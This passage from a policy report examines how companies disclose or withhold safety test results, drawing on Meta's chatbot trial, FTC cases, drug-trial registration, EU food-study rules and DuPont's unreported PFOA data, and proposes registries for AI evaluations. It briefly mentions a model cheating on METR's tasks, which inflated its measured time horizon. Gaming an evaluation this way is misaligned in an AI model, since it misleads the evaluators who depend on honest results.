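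The product was not on the market, as the headline of Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) shows. Meta replied that it had held the product back because of the test results, and that this was the purpose of testing. The university's notice doesn't mention that the product was unreleased, so a parent who read only the notice might assume that children had been using it.

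The percentages are also easy to misread. Testers of this kind choose their questions to provoke failures, so the 67% figure does not measure how often ordinary conversations would have gone wrong. To interpret it, a reader would need to know how many conversations there were, how hard the testers tried to provoke violations, and what counted as one.

Meta's reply is a good one for this product, but it applies less to the chatbots that teenagers could already use. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes other internal documents from the same case, which became public in January. According to those documents, Mark Zuckerberg approved letting minors use chatbot companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.

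Meta may also have known how its competitors' chatbots handled such conversations. According to The Decoder, a WIRED investigation found that Meta had secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, sending more than 45,000 prompts in one round in August 2025. Many were written as if by children in crisis. Meta called this standard safety testing. The documents WIRED saw didn't show what Meta did with the answers, so the public can't compare the failure rate it has for one unreleased Meta product with any other.

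### How a lawsuit brings out private results

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Discovery covers commissioned reports as well as in-house ones. A confidentiality agreement between a developer and an evaluator does not override a court's order, and OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts allow for this. The developer's opponent can also demand the report directly from the evaluator.

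Discovery does not itself make a document public. Judges often order both sides to keep what they receive confidential, and most cases settle before trial. The public usually sees a test result only if someone files it in open court or a witness discusses it. Even then, publication is selective because the lawyers have picked the results that help their client.

Meta's tests became public because a state attorney general had the money and patience to take the case to trial. A bank choosing a chatbot cannot wait for a trial. Discovery can also discourage companies from testing, much as a duty to publish can. Meta ran a test, found a serious fault and held back the product, and the state then used the test against the company.

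### The judgment

The jury decided whether Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, which covers misleading omissions as well as false statements. Meta argued that it had disclosed the risks and "did not deceive anyone", according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*. In March the jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. To count the violations, jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 had used the platforms without being properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if properly informed.

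A second trial was held without a jury, and in August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) puts the resulting payment at $567 million, which brings the total to $942 million. Meta said it would appeal.

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) orders Meta to prevent users under 18 in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. The court reasoned that Meta should have expected teenagers to misuse the chatbots. Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how often adolescents got around its other safeguards, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that they did not use them as instructed.

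The judgment also shows that a company can publish regular safety figures and still leave the public badly informed. Meta already issued reports on how common violations of its rules were. An expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, testified that these measured Meta's performance against its own ability to detect problems, not how often users ran into them. The reports were also hard to find, since app users had to go through a menu, a help page and a link to the community guidelines. Biedscheid found the reports insufficient to inform young users or to correct Meta's misrepresentations.

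Meta must now show every user in New Mexico a banner with links to its safety information, at least once a month for adults and at least once a week for users under 18. New users under 18 will also see daily explanations of safe use for their first 30 days. Meta must file public reports on its compliance twice a year for five years. None of these disclosure orders requires Meta to publish its tests. But it must keep its programmes for outside researchers open, and university oversight boards, not Meta, will decide who qualifies and which methods are appropriate.

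Biedscheid refused the state's request for an independent child safety monitor. The judge compared the role to that of a factory monitor, who normally checks known pollutants against known limits, and said the state wanted one who would also choose the pollutants and set the limits. A court asked to appoint an outside evaluator for an AI developer could face the same difficulty, because there are few agreed limits on what a model may do.

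### Evidence for advertising claims

Most companies never face such a trial, but all must follow rules about what they say when selling a product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal enforcer, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its 1984 policy statement on advertising requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Evidence found afterwards does not undo the violation. How much evidence the company needs depends on the kind of claim, the harm if it is false, the cost of testing it and what experts in the field would expect.

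If a company mentions a particular level of proof in an advertisement, it must have at least that much. To advertise that "our model refuses dangerous biology questions", the company needs a reasonable basis, which might be an in-house test. If it advertises that "independent tests show that our model refuses dangerous biology questions", it must have independent tests that show this.

Under the FTC's endorsement guides, a company must disclose a connection with an endorser if the audience would not expect it and it could affect how much they trust the endorsement. One example in the guides closely resembles a commissioned AI test. A drug company pays a large share of the cost of a study that an outside research organisation designs and runs. If the company advertises the results as that organisation's findings, it should still disclose the payment. By this reasoning, OpenAI should have disclosed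 its funding of FrontierMath when it promoted o3's score, at least if the announcement counted as advertising. However, the guides explain how the FTC interprets the law, and breaching them is not automatically illegal.

State laws can also apply to false statements about outside reviews. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury in a separate case found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* lists the subjects of the lies, including Facebook's outside investigation of app developers after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained users' data. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports the penalty that followed in October. Meta had already said it would appeal the verdict, and argued that the jury had not found that anyone in the state saw the statements or was harmed by them.

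### IntelliVision and Workado

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software for home security systems. It claimed that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". It also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images.

IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body that publishes its test results. The FTC pointed out in its complaint that the error rates in those results differed by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision's algorithms were not among the top 100 on one common measure, how often the software fails to match two pictures of the same person. Because the results were public, anyone could check the company's claims against them. If IntelliVision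 had commissioned the same tests privately, the FTC would have needed a reason to investigate before it could find that the results contradicted those claims.

IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the order became final in January 2025. The FTC's *Decision and Order* allows the company to make claims about accuracy or bias only if it has competent and reliable testing to support them. It must document the tests, including anything that "calls into question or contradicts the results". For five years after it last makes a claim, it must also keep any other study in its possession that undermines the claim, and the FTC can demand these records on ten days' notice. A company under such an order could not safely advertise one passed test and throw away four failed ones, but it would have to give the failed results only to the FTC, on request, and not to customers.

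Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the National Law Review, independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose writing, roughly the same as a coin toss. The FTC alleged that Workado had built the tool to classify only academic writing. The final order of August 2025 required Workado to have evidence for any claim about its detectors, to keep that evidence and to email eligible customers about the settlement.

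Both cases began with a specific claim about a product. If Workado had sold its detector without mentioning accuracy, these rules would probably not have required it to measure the detector's accuracy, let alone publish the 53% result.

### Demands for information

The FTC can also ask for test results without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they tested for harm to children before and after release, and what they told users and parents about the risks.

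Companies must answer these orders, so the FTC can use them to obtain bad results that a company has never mentioned. The FTC may publish a study based on the answers, but the law bars it from disclosing trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The public may therefore learn what is common in the industry without learning which company's chatbot did worst.

### Tests ordered through lawyers

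A company that worries about discovery can ask its lawyers to order the test. American law protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice (attorney-client privilege) and gives some protection to documents prepared because of expected litigation (the work-product doctrine). If either applies, the other side in a lawsuit may never see the report.

A ruling against the bank Capital One shows that commissioning a report through lawyers doesn't always keep it confidential. In 2019 a hacker stole data on about 106 million of the bank's credit card customers and applicants. The bank's law firm hired Mandiant, a security company, to investigate and write a report. When customers sued and asked for the report, Capital One argued that it was protected because its lawyers had commissioned it in anticipation of lawsuits.

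In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report, and a district judge upheld the order the next month. Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for much the same work, and the new agreement mainly changed who directed that work. Capital One first paid from an existing retainer that it had classed as a business expense, not a legal one. It also gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned a very similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit.

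An ordinary pre-release test of an AI model is like Mandiant's report in that a developer needs it to decide on safeguards and a launch date whether or not it expects a lawsuit. A test ordered after a user's death, to help lawyers prepare a defence, has a much better claim to protection. A developer could also run two investigations, one for its engineers and one for its lawyers. The retailer Target did this after a 2013 data breach, and a court let it keep most of the lawyers' material private.

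The facts themselves are not privileged, so a witness may still have to say under oath what the model did. The greater danger may be that the company's engineers who could fix the fault don't see the report, because lawyers will want few people to read it so that it stays protected. Anthropic excluded legally privileged material from METR's access, so an embedded evaluator could also miss a test that went through the legal department.

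### When a company makes no claim

A company can sometimes break the law by leaving information out. It deceives customers if it tells them half the truth, for example by advertising "extensive outside safety testing" when the tests went badly. Selling a product can also imply that it is fit for normal use. But the FTC has generally been reluctant to call it deception when a company has said nothing on a subject.

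The FTC can sometimes call it unfair instead. In a 1984 case, International Harvester had known for years that hot fuel could spurt from some of its tractors but had not adequately warned farmers. The FTC decided this was unfair but not deceptive, because the injuries were serious, farmers could not reasonably avoid a danger they didn't know about, and a warning would have cost little. That reasoning might cover a chatbot that encourages its users to harm themselves. It fits the virus example less well, because the FTC's test concerns injury to consumers, and most of the victims would not be consumers. Some industries have separate duties to report hazards to a regulator, described in a later section.

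If a developer publishes a summary of its biology tests, the FTC, a state attorney general or a customer can compare its claims with the full results, and the developer may be liable if the summary is too flattering. A cautious lawyer might well advise that developer to say less next time, because a developer that publishes nothing has made no claims to check.

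## Drug trials and food safety studies: registering tests before the results are known

Drug companies must test their products on people before selling them, and for decades they also largely decided which results doctors could read. Medicine has much better evidence than AI about which results go unpublished, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, saw nearly all of them. A company must register with the FDA every trial that it intends to use in an application to sell a drug. It must set out beforehand how it will collect and analyse the data, and afterwards report what those methods found and hand over the raw data. The FDA's files therefore contain failed trials as well as successful ones, and researchers can compare them with what the journals printed.

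### The antidepressant trials

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, made this comparison for 12 antidepressants, which the FDA had assessed using 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA called a trial positive if the drug beat a placebo on the main measure, which the company had named in advance. It called other trials questionable, including some in which the drug failed on the main measure but succeeded on several others.

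| FDA's judgement | Trials | Journal article agrees with the FDA | Journal article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's judgement | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. According to the FDA, only 51% of all the trials were positive.

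The journals also made the drugs look more effective. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's effect size, which is the difference between the average results of the drug and placebo groups, divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. For individual drugs, the journals' figure was 11% to 69% higher. When only the published trials were counted, the average in the FDA's data was 0.37. So roughly 0.06 of the difference came from leaving out unpublished trials, and the other 0.04 from articles that reported better figures than the FDA had for the same trials.

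Each of the drugs did beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues combined its trials. But a doctor weighing a modest benefit against side effects would have overestimated the benefit by about a third.

The comparison can't show whether companies withheld the missing trials or journals rejected them. It may also slightly overstate the problem, because Turner and colleagues ignored articles that covered several trials at once, and some of the 23 missing trials had probably appeared in such articles.

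A simple duty to publish would not have caught the 11 trials that journals presented as positive, because all of them were published. In each, the drug had failed on the main measure, and the article highlighted a more favourable one. Nine articles left out the original measure, and the other two gave it less prominence. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* describes a larger collection of 105 trials, including all 74 trials discussed here. Of the 52 negative or questionable trials in that collection, 25 were published. Ten of those were published with positive results, and another five had abstracts that concluded that the treatment worked.

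Switching measures would be at least as easy in an AI test. METR published all three of its estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have decided how to count cheating after seeing the answers. Readers can detect such a switch only if they have a record of the original plan.

### Registration and the American statute

Medical journals created an incentive to make such a record. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if a public registry had listed it by the time the first patients enrolled. The rule applied to trials that began recruiting from July 2005 (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005, *Update on Trials Registration*). The committee now recommends it to all medical journals.

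The rule works because companies must register a trial before they know its result. A company that wants to be able to publish a good result in a leading journal has to register at the start, so readers know that a result should eventually exist. In the earlier model of silence, registration raises p, the probability that a result exists, to nearly 1 for that trial, so a long silence becomes a bad sign. The registry entry also names the trial's main measure, so readers can check whether the article switched to another.

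But a journal can punish a company only by refusing its article, and a company with a bad result may not want an article. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 went further by requiring results. It covers most trials of drugs and medical devices that the FDA regulates, except for the earliest safety trials in people (phase 1) and small feasibility studies of devices. It works in three steps:

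1. The sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) registers it on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient.
2. Within a year of collecting the last data on the main measure, the sponsor posts the results there. This applies even if it stopped the trial early. Measures that take longer have their own later deadlines.
3. The National Library of Medicine, which runs the website, checks the quality of the submission and makes it public.

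The sponsor posts tables of results, not an article, so it can no longer blame a journal for turning the trial down.

A sponsor may delay the results if the FDA has not yet approved the product for any use. The National Library of Medicine explains that the sponsor must certify that it is still developing the product and is seeking approval or may do so later. Sponsors can also delay results while they seek approval for a new use of an existing product. According to MedDeviceGuide, a website for device makers, the results of a trial of an unapproved device are due 30 days after approval or two years after the certification, whichever comes first. A company that finished such a trial in January 2026 and certified a delay that December could keep the results private until December 2028.

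The delay is a compromise between publication and commercial secrecy. It protects a company from competitors while the company has nothing to sell, but the delay has an end date, and the public can see from the registry that the trial took place. OpenAI's supplier clauses, by contrast, can keep the results for an abandoned model secret indefinitely, and the public may never learn that the model was tested.

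### Compliance without fines

Many sponsors have missed the deadline for reporting trial results. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found compliance "poor, and not improving", and thought this was probably because regulators did not enforce the law. Of 4,209 trials with results due between March 2018 and September 2019, only 41% reported on time, according to Steenhuysen's report on the study. Late reports raised the share to 64%, according to InSight+, an Australian medical magazine.

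More recent figures are somewhat better. FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers had no results on the website. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026) cites a figure of 21.5% from an independent tracking tool. The estimates differ partly because nobody can be certain which trials the law covers without examining the FDA's file on each one. Neither figure shows how many sponsors reported on time. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to new drugs approved between 2016 and 2024, and found that posting results took longer, on average, than the one-year limit.

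The law allows serious penalties. The FDA first sends the sponsor a warning, called a pre-notice, and then a formal notice of noncompliance. If the sponsor still does nothing for 30 days, the FDA can seek fines of up to $10,000 a day, or more than $3.6 million over a year. But the FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* lists only eight formal notices since 2021 and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency wrote to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026.

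The few notices seem to have usually brought compliance, according to UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines. In March 2026 the FDA tried a cheaper method, emailing more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about over 3,000 trials with results apparently missing. TranspariMED, which had suggested this approach, expects the emails to get hundreds of results published. Christopher Morten, a law professor at New York University, worried that they might be "more symbolic than substantive", and Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted fines.

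Sponsors sometimes fail to report trial results without meaning to hide them. Two lawyers who advise sponsors say in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) that some don't know about the duty to report, or think only about publishing in a journal and forget the separate deadline. DeVito and colleagues found that companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, although companies have more to lose from a bad result. According to TranspariMED, this is because academics gain little for their careers by reporting a treatment that failed. An AI evaluator that has three weeks for a test and another test waiting could neglect its reports for equally innocent reasons.

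Even a poorly enforced registry gives outsiders a list of the trials that should have results. DeVito and colleagues could therefore count the missing results and name the sponsors responsible. SemiAnalysis had no such list when it counted Chinese AI models without published safety results, so it could not tell how many had been tested.

### Whether the journals improved

Registration seems to have made the published record more accurate. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants approved by the FDA between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). For the older drugs, by the same paper's count, they had accurately reported 11% of the negative trials (the 2008 figures give 8%). The average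 effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, so the inflation had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05. Because the newer drugs' average effect was also smaller, relative inflation fell less, from 32% to about 21%.

The paper's list of trials also shows which ones had registry numbers. Journals accurately reported six of the eight negative trials with a number, but only one of the seven without. Those seven include all five negative trials of the drug vilazodone, none of which appeared in a journal. A doctor reading about vilazodone would have found two trials, both positive, while the FDA had seen seven.

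This pattern is what one would expect if registration works, but it is weak evidence. There are only 15 negative trials, and those without numbers may be older, from a time when companies had fewer reasons to be open. The typical newer trial also had about three times as many patients as the typical older one, and a large trial is harder to leave unpublished.

Companies give the FDA the results of their failed trials because it can refuse to approve the drug, but they post results on the public registry less reliably because they have faced almost no consequences for failing to do so. A reform of European food law similarly puts a product's approval at risk if the company doesn't register its studies.

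### The European rule for food studies

Companies that want to sell a pesticide, food additive or genetically modified food in the European Union must supply studies of its safety. They choose the laboratories and pay them. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the studies, and the European Commission and member states then decide whether to authorise the product. In 2017 more than a million people supported a petition against the weedkiller glyphosate, which also demanded that public authorities, not manufacturers, commission the studies behind pesticide approvals. The EU kept the principle that companies pay to prove their products safe, but it made their studies much harder to hide. Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021, added these rules to the EU's general food law:

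1. Before a study begins, the company notifies EFSA of its title and scope, the laboratory, and the starting and planned completion dates. This applies to any study that the company orders or carries out itself to support an application.
2. A laboratory in the EU must separately notify EFSA of the study and name the company that ordered it. Laboratories elsewhere have this duty only if the EU has an agreement with their country.
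3. When the company applies for authorisation, EFSA compares the studies in the application with those in its database.
4. If the application relies on a study that nobody notified, or leaves out one that somebody did, the company must give a valid reason. Otherwise the application is invalid.
5. The company can apply again after it notifies or supplies the missing study, but EFSA then waits six months before it starts to assess whether the new application is valid.

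EFSA may also find during its assessment that the company submitted only part of a notified study. If the company has no good reason for leaving data out, EFSA's deadline is suspended until six months after the company supplies all the data.

Registering studies in advance catches selective commissioning. Suppose a company that wants approval for a sweetener orders the same rat study from five laboratories. Four find liver damage and one doesn't, and the company submits only that one. A duty to publish results would cover the other four, but a regulator that doesn't know they exist can't notice that they are missing. The company might also stop a study as soon as the first rats fall ill, and claim that it never produced a result. Under the European rule, EFSA has a record of all five studies before anyone knows the results. For most of them, both the company and the laboratory have to notify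 EFSA, so the company could hide a study only if the laboratory broke the law too.

Knowing the results of every test can completely change what a good result means. In the earlier example of noisy AI tests, a sound model passed 90% of the time and a mediocre one 30%. If the developer ran five tests and would announce any pass, an announcement raised the probability that the model was sound from 50% to only about 55%. Suppose the reader also learns that the other four tests failed. A sound model would do this badly in about one in 2,200 sets of five tests, and a mediocre one in about 36% of them, so the probability that the model is sound falls to about 0.1%. Knowing that the other tests failed is far more useful than knowing only how many were run. This is why the European rule requires companies to submit their studies as well as give notice of them.

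The rule does not stop every kind of selective commissioning. A company can still choose a laboratory with a reputation for lenient conclusions, or a design that is unlikely to find harm, although EFSA will see which laboratory it chose. It can decide not to investigate a worrying possibility, unless another EU rule requires that study. It might call early work "exploratory" and argue that it never meant the study to support an application. If the laboratory is in a country without an agreement, EFSA may have to rely on what the company tells it.

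The public also learns less than EFSA does. EFSA publishes the studies in a valid application, except for certain kinds of confidential information, such as manufacturing details, if the company shows that disclosure could significantly harm it. But EFSA publishes the notifications only after it has received an application and decided which parts of the studies to disclose. If the sweetener does so badly that the company never applies, the notifications stay private. The most alarming results are therefore the least likely to become public, as under OpenAI's 2025 contract terms, but here a public authority at least knows that the studies took place.

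| | Journals' rule | American statute | European food rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must register | Anyone who wants to publish the trial in these journals | The sponsor | The company, and separately any laboratory in the EU |
| When | Before the first patient enrols | Within 21 days of the first patient enrolling | Before the study starts |
| When the public learns of the test | At registration | Soon after registration | After an application |
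| When results must come out | No duty | Within a year of completion, with permitted delays | After a valid application |
| Penalty | Journals refuse the article | Fines, in theory | An invalid or delayed application |

### What carries over to AI tests

The notification itself would be easy to adapt to AI tests. Writing down a title, a scope, an evaluator's name and two dates takes a few minutes, which is little work even for a test as short as SecureBio's eight-day test of GPT-5.5. But a registry for AI tests would need a rule about which tests to include (a later section covers the proposals). Developers run automated tests on many versions of a model during training, and listing them all would make the few that matter hard to find. The European rule sensibly covers only studies meant to support an application. It includes studies that companies carry out themselves, so a company cannot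 avoid notification by moving a test in-house.

The European timing suits AI better than the American. A drug company can't easily keep a large trial secret because it has to recruit patients, but an AI developer can keep its tests secret, and a public notice that METR was testing a new model would reveal the developer's launch plans. A confidential record made before the test and published at launch would keep those plans private. For a model that the developer abandons, the American idea of a delay with an end date seems better than permanent secrecy.

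Fixed protocols are harder for AI evaluators to copy. Drug researchers can choose a trial's main measure years in advance because they broadly know what might happen, but AI evaluators often don't. If METR had decided in advance to count cheating as success, it would have been committed to a figure of more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did not believe. Turner and colleagues acknowledged in 2008 that the plan agreed in advance is not necessarily the best one. But it prevents researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the one that came out well. An evaluator could get most of this benefit, and still be free to follow up surprises, by registering its main questions and danger thresholds and marking anything it added later as unplanned.

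An AI product also changes during testing, which a drug generally does not. A registry entry would need to identify the version tested and link it to the one released. Otherwise the developer could argue that a bad result concerned another product.

American deadlines would be far too slow for AI tests. A year after METR's three-week test of GPT-5, OpenAI had released several stronger models. A useful deadline for an AI test that bears on safety would be the model's launch, or a few weeks after the test if the developer is already using the model internally. The European penalty of a six-month wait would hurt an AI developer much more than a pesticide maker, because a rival could release a better model in that time. Even a delay of a few weeks might be enough to make developers keep honest records.

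But in most countries no regulator has to approve an AI model before its launch, so there is no application to delay. An AI registry backed only by fines could end up like ClinicalTrials.gov, where roughly a fifth to a third of the required results are missing. The journal editors had no legal powers, but they controlled something companies wanted. Large customers are probably best placed to do the same for AI. A bank or a government department could refuse to consider any test result in a sales pitch unless the developer had registered the test before it began. This would work better for reliability tests than for the virus test, since few customers would choose a model because it had passed that one.

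## DuPont's unreported studies and the duty to report hazards

A registry covers every test of a certain kind, whatever the result. A duty to report hazards is narrower. It requires a company that learns something alarming about its product to tell a regulator quickly, even if the company never publishes the study. In the virus example, a government would learn of the danger while the details stayed private. Some new AI laws contain versions of this duty, which a later section describes. American law has had one such duty for chemicals and another for consumer products since the 1970s, and regulators have accused large companies of violating both.

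### Section 8(e) and the chemical PFOA

Under Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The company does not have to report information that it knows the EPA already has. Congress worried that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* gives the example of vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

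Since 2003, "immediately" has meant within 30 days, according to the EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. A company must report the hazards it knows about but doesn't have to look for them. EPA staff screen each report, alert other agencies and publish whatever the company has not claimed as confidential. The EPA doesn't have to act on a report, but many companies have told it that they warned workers, changed labels or stopped production because of the data they sent in.

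DuPont began using PFOA in 1951 to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. The chemical does not break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. Lawsuits later forced DuPont to hand over thousands of internal documents. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) and *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) use these documents to work out what the company knew and when.

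| Year | What DuPont learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | PFOA was highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed | Kept the finding internal |
| 1978 | Many exposed workers had raised liver enzymes | Had the samples re-examined and adopted the more permissive definition of "normal" |
| 1979 | Two dogs died two days after a single dose | Kept the report private |
| 1981 | PFOA passed from pregnant workers to their babies, and two babies had eye or nostril defects | Moved women out of PFOA work but did not tell the EPA |
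| 1984 | PFOA had reached local tap water | Carried on without controlling emissions and more than doubled production |
| 1987–1991 | Tap water repeatedly exceeded DuPont's own safety guideline | Did not tell the EPA |

Section 8(e) took effect in 1977, so it covered the later findings. The two birth defects were weak evidence by themselves. Shapira and Zingales count seven monitored babies, while Gaber and colleagues count eight pregnancies. About 3% of American babies have a serious birth defect, so a group this small would have two or more cases by chance about 2% of the time. But in its monitoring plan, DuPont had treated a rate of 20% as alarming, and two in seven is 29%. The defects also resembled those that 3M, DuPont's PFOA supplier, had just reported in rats.

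In 2012 an independent panel of scientists linked DuPont's PFOA emissions to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer, but not to birth defects. The 1981 result may therefore have been a false alarm on that point, but the EPA could have begun asking questions about PFOA 20 years earlier if it had known of the result.

Shapira and Zingales calculate that silence probably made financial sense. In 1984, DuPont could have controlled its emissions for about $19 million. Because most of the legal penalties it eventually paid were decades away, they were worth only about $100 million in 1984. Leaving aside damage to its reputation, DuPont could expect to save money by polluting if it thought the chance of getting caught was below 19%. Nobody knows what odds its managers assumed, but the discovery took a good deal of luck. The EPA received the 1981 data only in March 2001, from Robert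 Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies but had taken the case of a farming family whose cattle were dying.

### The 2005 settlement

The EPA brought its case in 2004 and settled in December 2005. Seven of the eight counts alleged breaches of section 8(e). The eighth concerned a 1997 request for everything DuPont knew about PFOA's toxicity. DuPont did not mention the 1981 data in its reply. Under the settlement, DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and to spend $6.25 million on research and on safer chemistry lessons in local schools.

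This was the largest administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained. But Gaber and colleagues put DuPont's revenue from PFOA at about $1 billion a year, so the whole $16.5 million equaled about six days of that revenue. According to the EPA's memo on the settlement, the theoretical maximum penalty for withholding the 1981 data alone was $183.8 million, if every day of the nearly 20 years that DuPont withheld them was counted. The EPA feared that a judge would count only the last five years before the complaint, or would decide that the missing data had not directly disrupted the agency's work, which would have divided the maximum by 30.

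DuPont was ready to argue that the 1981 data were "merely confirmatory", because it had already given the EPA similar results from animals. According to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005), a spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from the EPA. DuPont admitted no liability. The case still seems to have made other companies more careful. The EPA noticed a significant increase in reports from industry after it filed its first complaint.

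### The amnesty of 1991

The EPA had known for years that companies were under-reporting. Its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) offered reduced penalties to companies that searched their files and submitted the studies they should have reported. They would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million however many studies they submitted. The usual maximum penalty at the time was $25,000 for each day a report was late. At first, companies had to agree that each late study was a violation, but within three months the EPA let them take part without admitting or denying it.

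The 123 companies that took part sent in about 10,500 reports, roughly 85 each. Shapira and Zingales put the total at 11,000, which they say was four times as many as the EPA had received in the previous 15 years. Taken at face value, these figures mean that companies had reported only about a fifth of what they should have.

That is probably too harsh, because the deal encouraged companies to send in doubtful cases. Each study they submitted came with protection from a much larger penalty, and once they reached the cap, further studies cost them nothing. But the count leaves out any studies that remained in the files of companies that did not join, or that participants still held back. DuPont took part and settled under the programme in 1996, but the EPA did not see the 1981 data for another five years. The true rate of compliance is unknown but was clearly poor, and the EPA could not have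 measured it from the reports it was receiving.

The amnesty also complicated the later case against DuPont, because the EPA revised the terms and guidance so often that a judge could not tell whether the agency had waived penalties for the unreported tap water results. A regulator that introduced a similar reporting duty for AI could still learn a lot from a short amnesty for old test results, if it kept the terms simple.

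### Treadmills and the 24-hour deadline

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods, gives companies much less time. Under section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report certain dangers within 24 hours, including an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death and a defect that could create a substantial hazard. As with chemicals, a company must report once it has information that reasonably supports such a conclusion, even if the information doesn't prove it.

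A company that is unsure whether it must report a hazard may investigate first, normally for no more than ten days. After that, the CPSC assumes that the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have revealed, so a company can't avoid the deadline by leaving complaints unread.

Peloton began receiving reports in December 2018 that its Tread+ treadmill was pulling people, pets and objects underneath it. By the time it told the CPSC, it had more than 150 such reports, including reports of 13 injuries and a child's death, according to CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023). Peloton recalled the treadmill in May 2021 and later agreed to pay $19.065 million. Arnold & Porter's *CPSC's Civil Penalty Settlement with Peloton Has a Big Number* (2023) explains that $16.025 million of this was for late reporting, the most the law allowed. The rest was for distributing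 treadmills after the recall.

One of the four commissioners, Peter Feldman, voted for the settlement but complained that the CPSC had no coherent policy on penalties. According to *Peloton to Pay $19M for Recall Failures*, he compared Peloton with Vornado Air, a repeat offender that had paid only $7.5 million after a similar number of incidents. A fixed maximum also has the weakness that once a company has delayed long enough to risk the full fine, waiting another month may add nothing to it.

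The public may hear of a hazard well after the CPSC does. Section 6(b) of the same Act requires the CPSC to take reasonable steps to ensure that information identifying a manufacturer is accurate and fair before releasing it. Companies generally get ten days to comment, according to CPSC's *Timing*, though the CPSC can shorten this if public health and safety require it. Hazard reports have extra protection. The CPSC normally can't disclose one unless the company agrees or the CPSC accepts a plan to fix the problem, begins formal proceedings, or publishes a finding that public safety requires disclosure.

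In April 2021 the CPSC publicly warned families with small children or pets to stop using the Tread+. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading, but recalled the treadmill less than three weeks later.

Companies are probably more willing to report doubtful cases if their reports aren't published immediately, and a public false alarm could ruin a small manufacturer. But while the report stays confidential, parents don't know to keep their children away from the machine. Delaying publication until there is a fix makes sense for AI faults that attackers could exploit. It doesn't make sense when a chatbot is harming its own users, because they can protect themselves as soon as they know.

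### Who decides that a finding is serious

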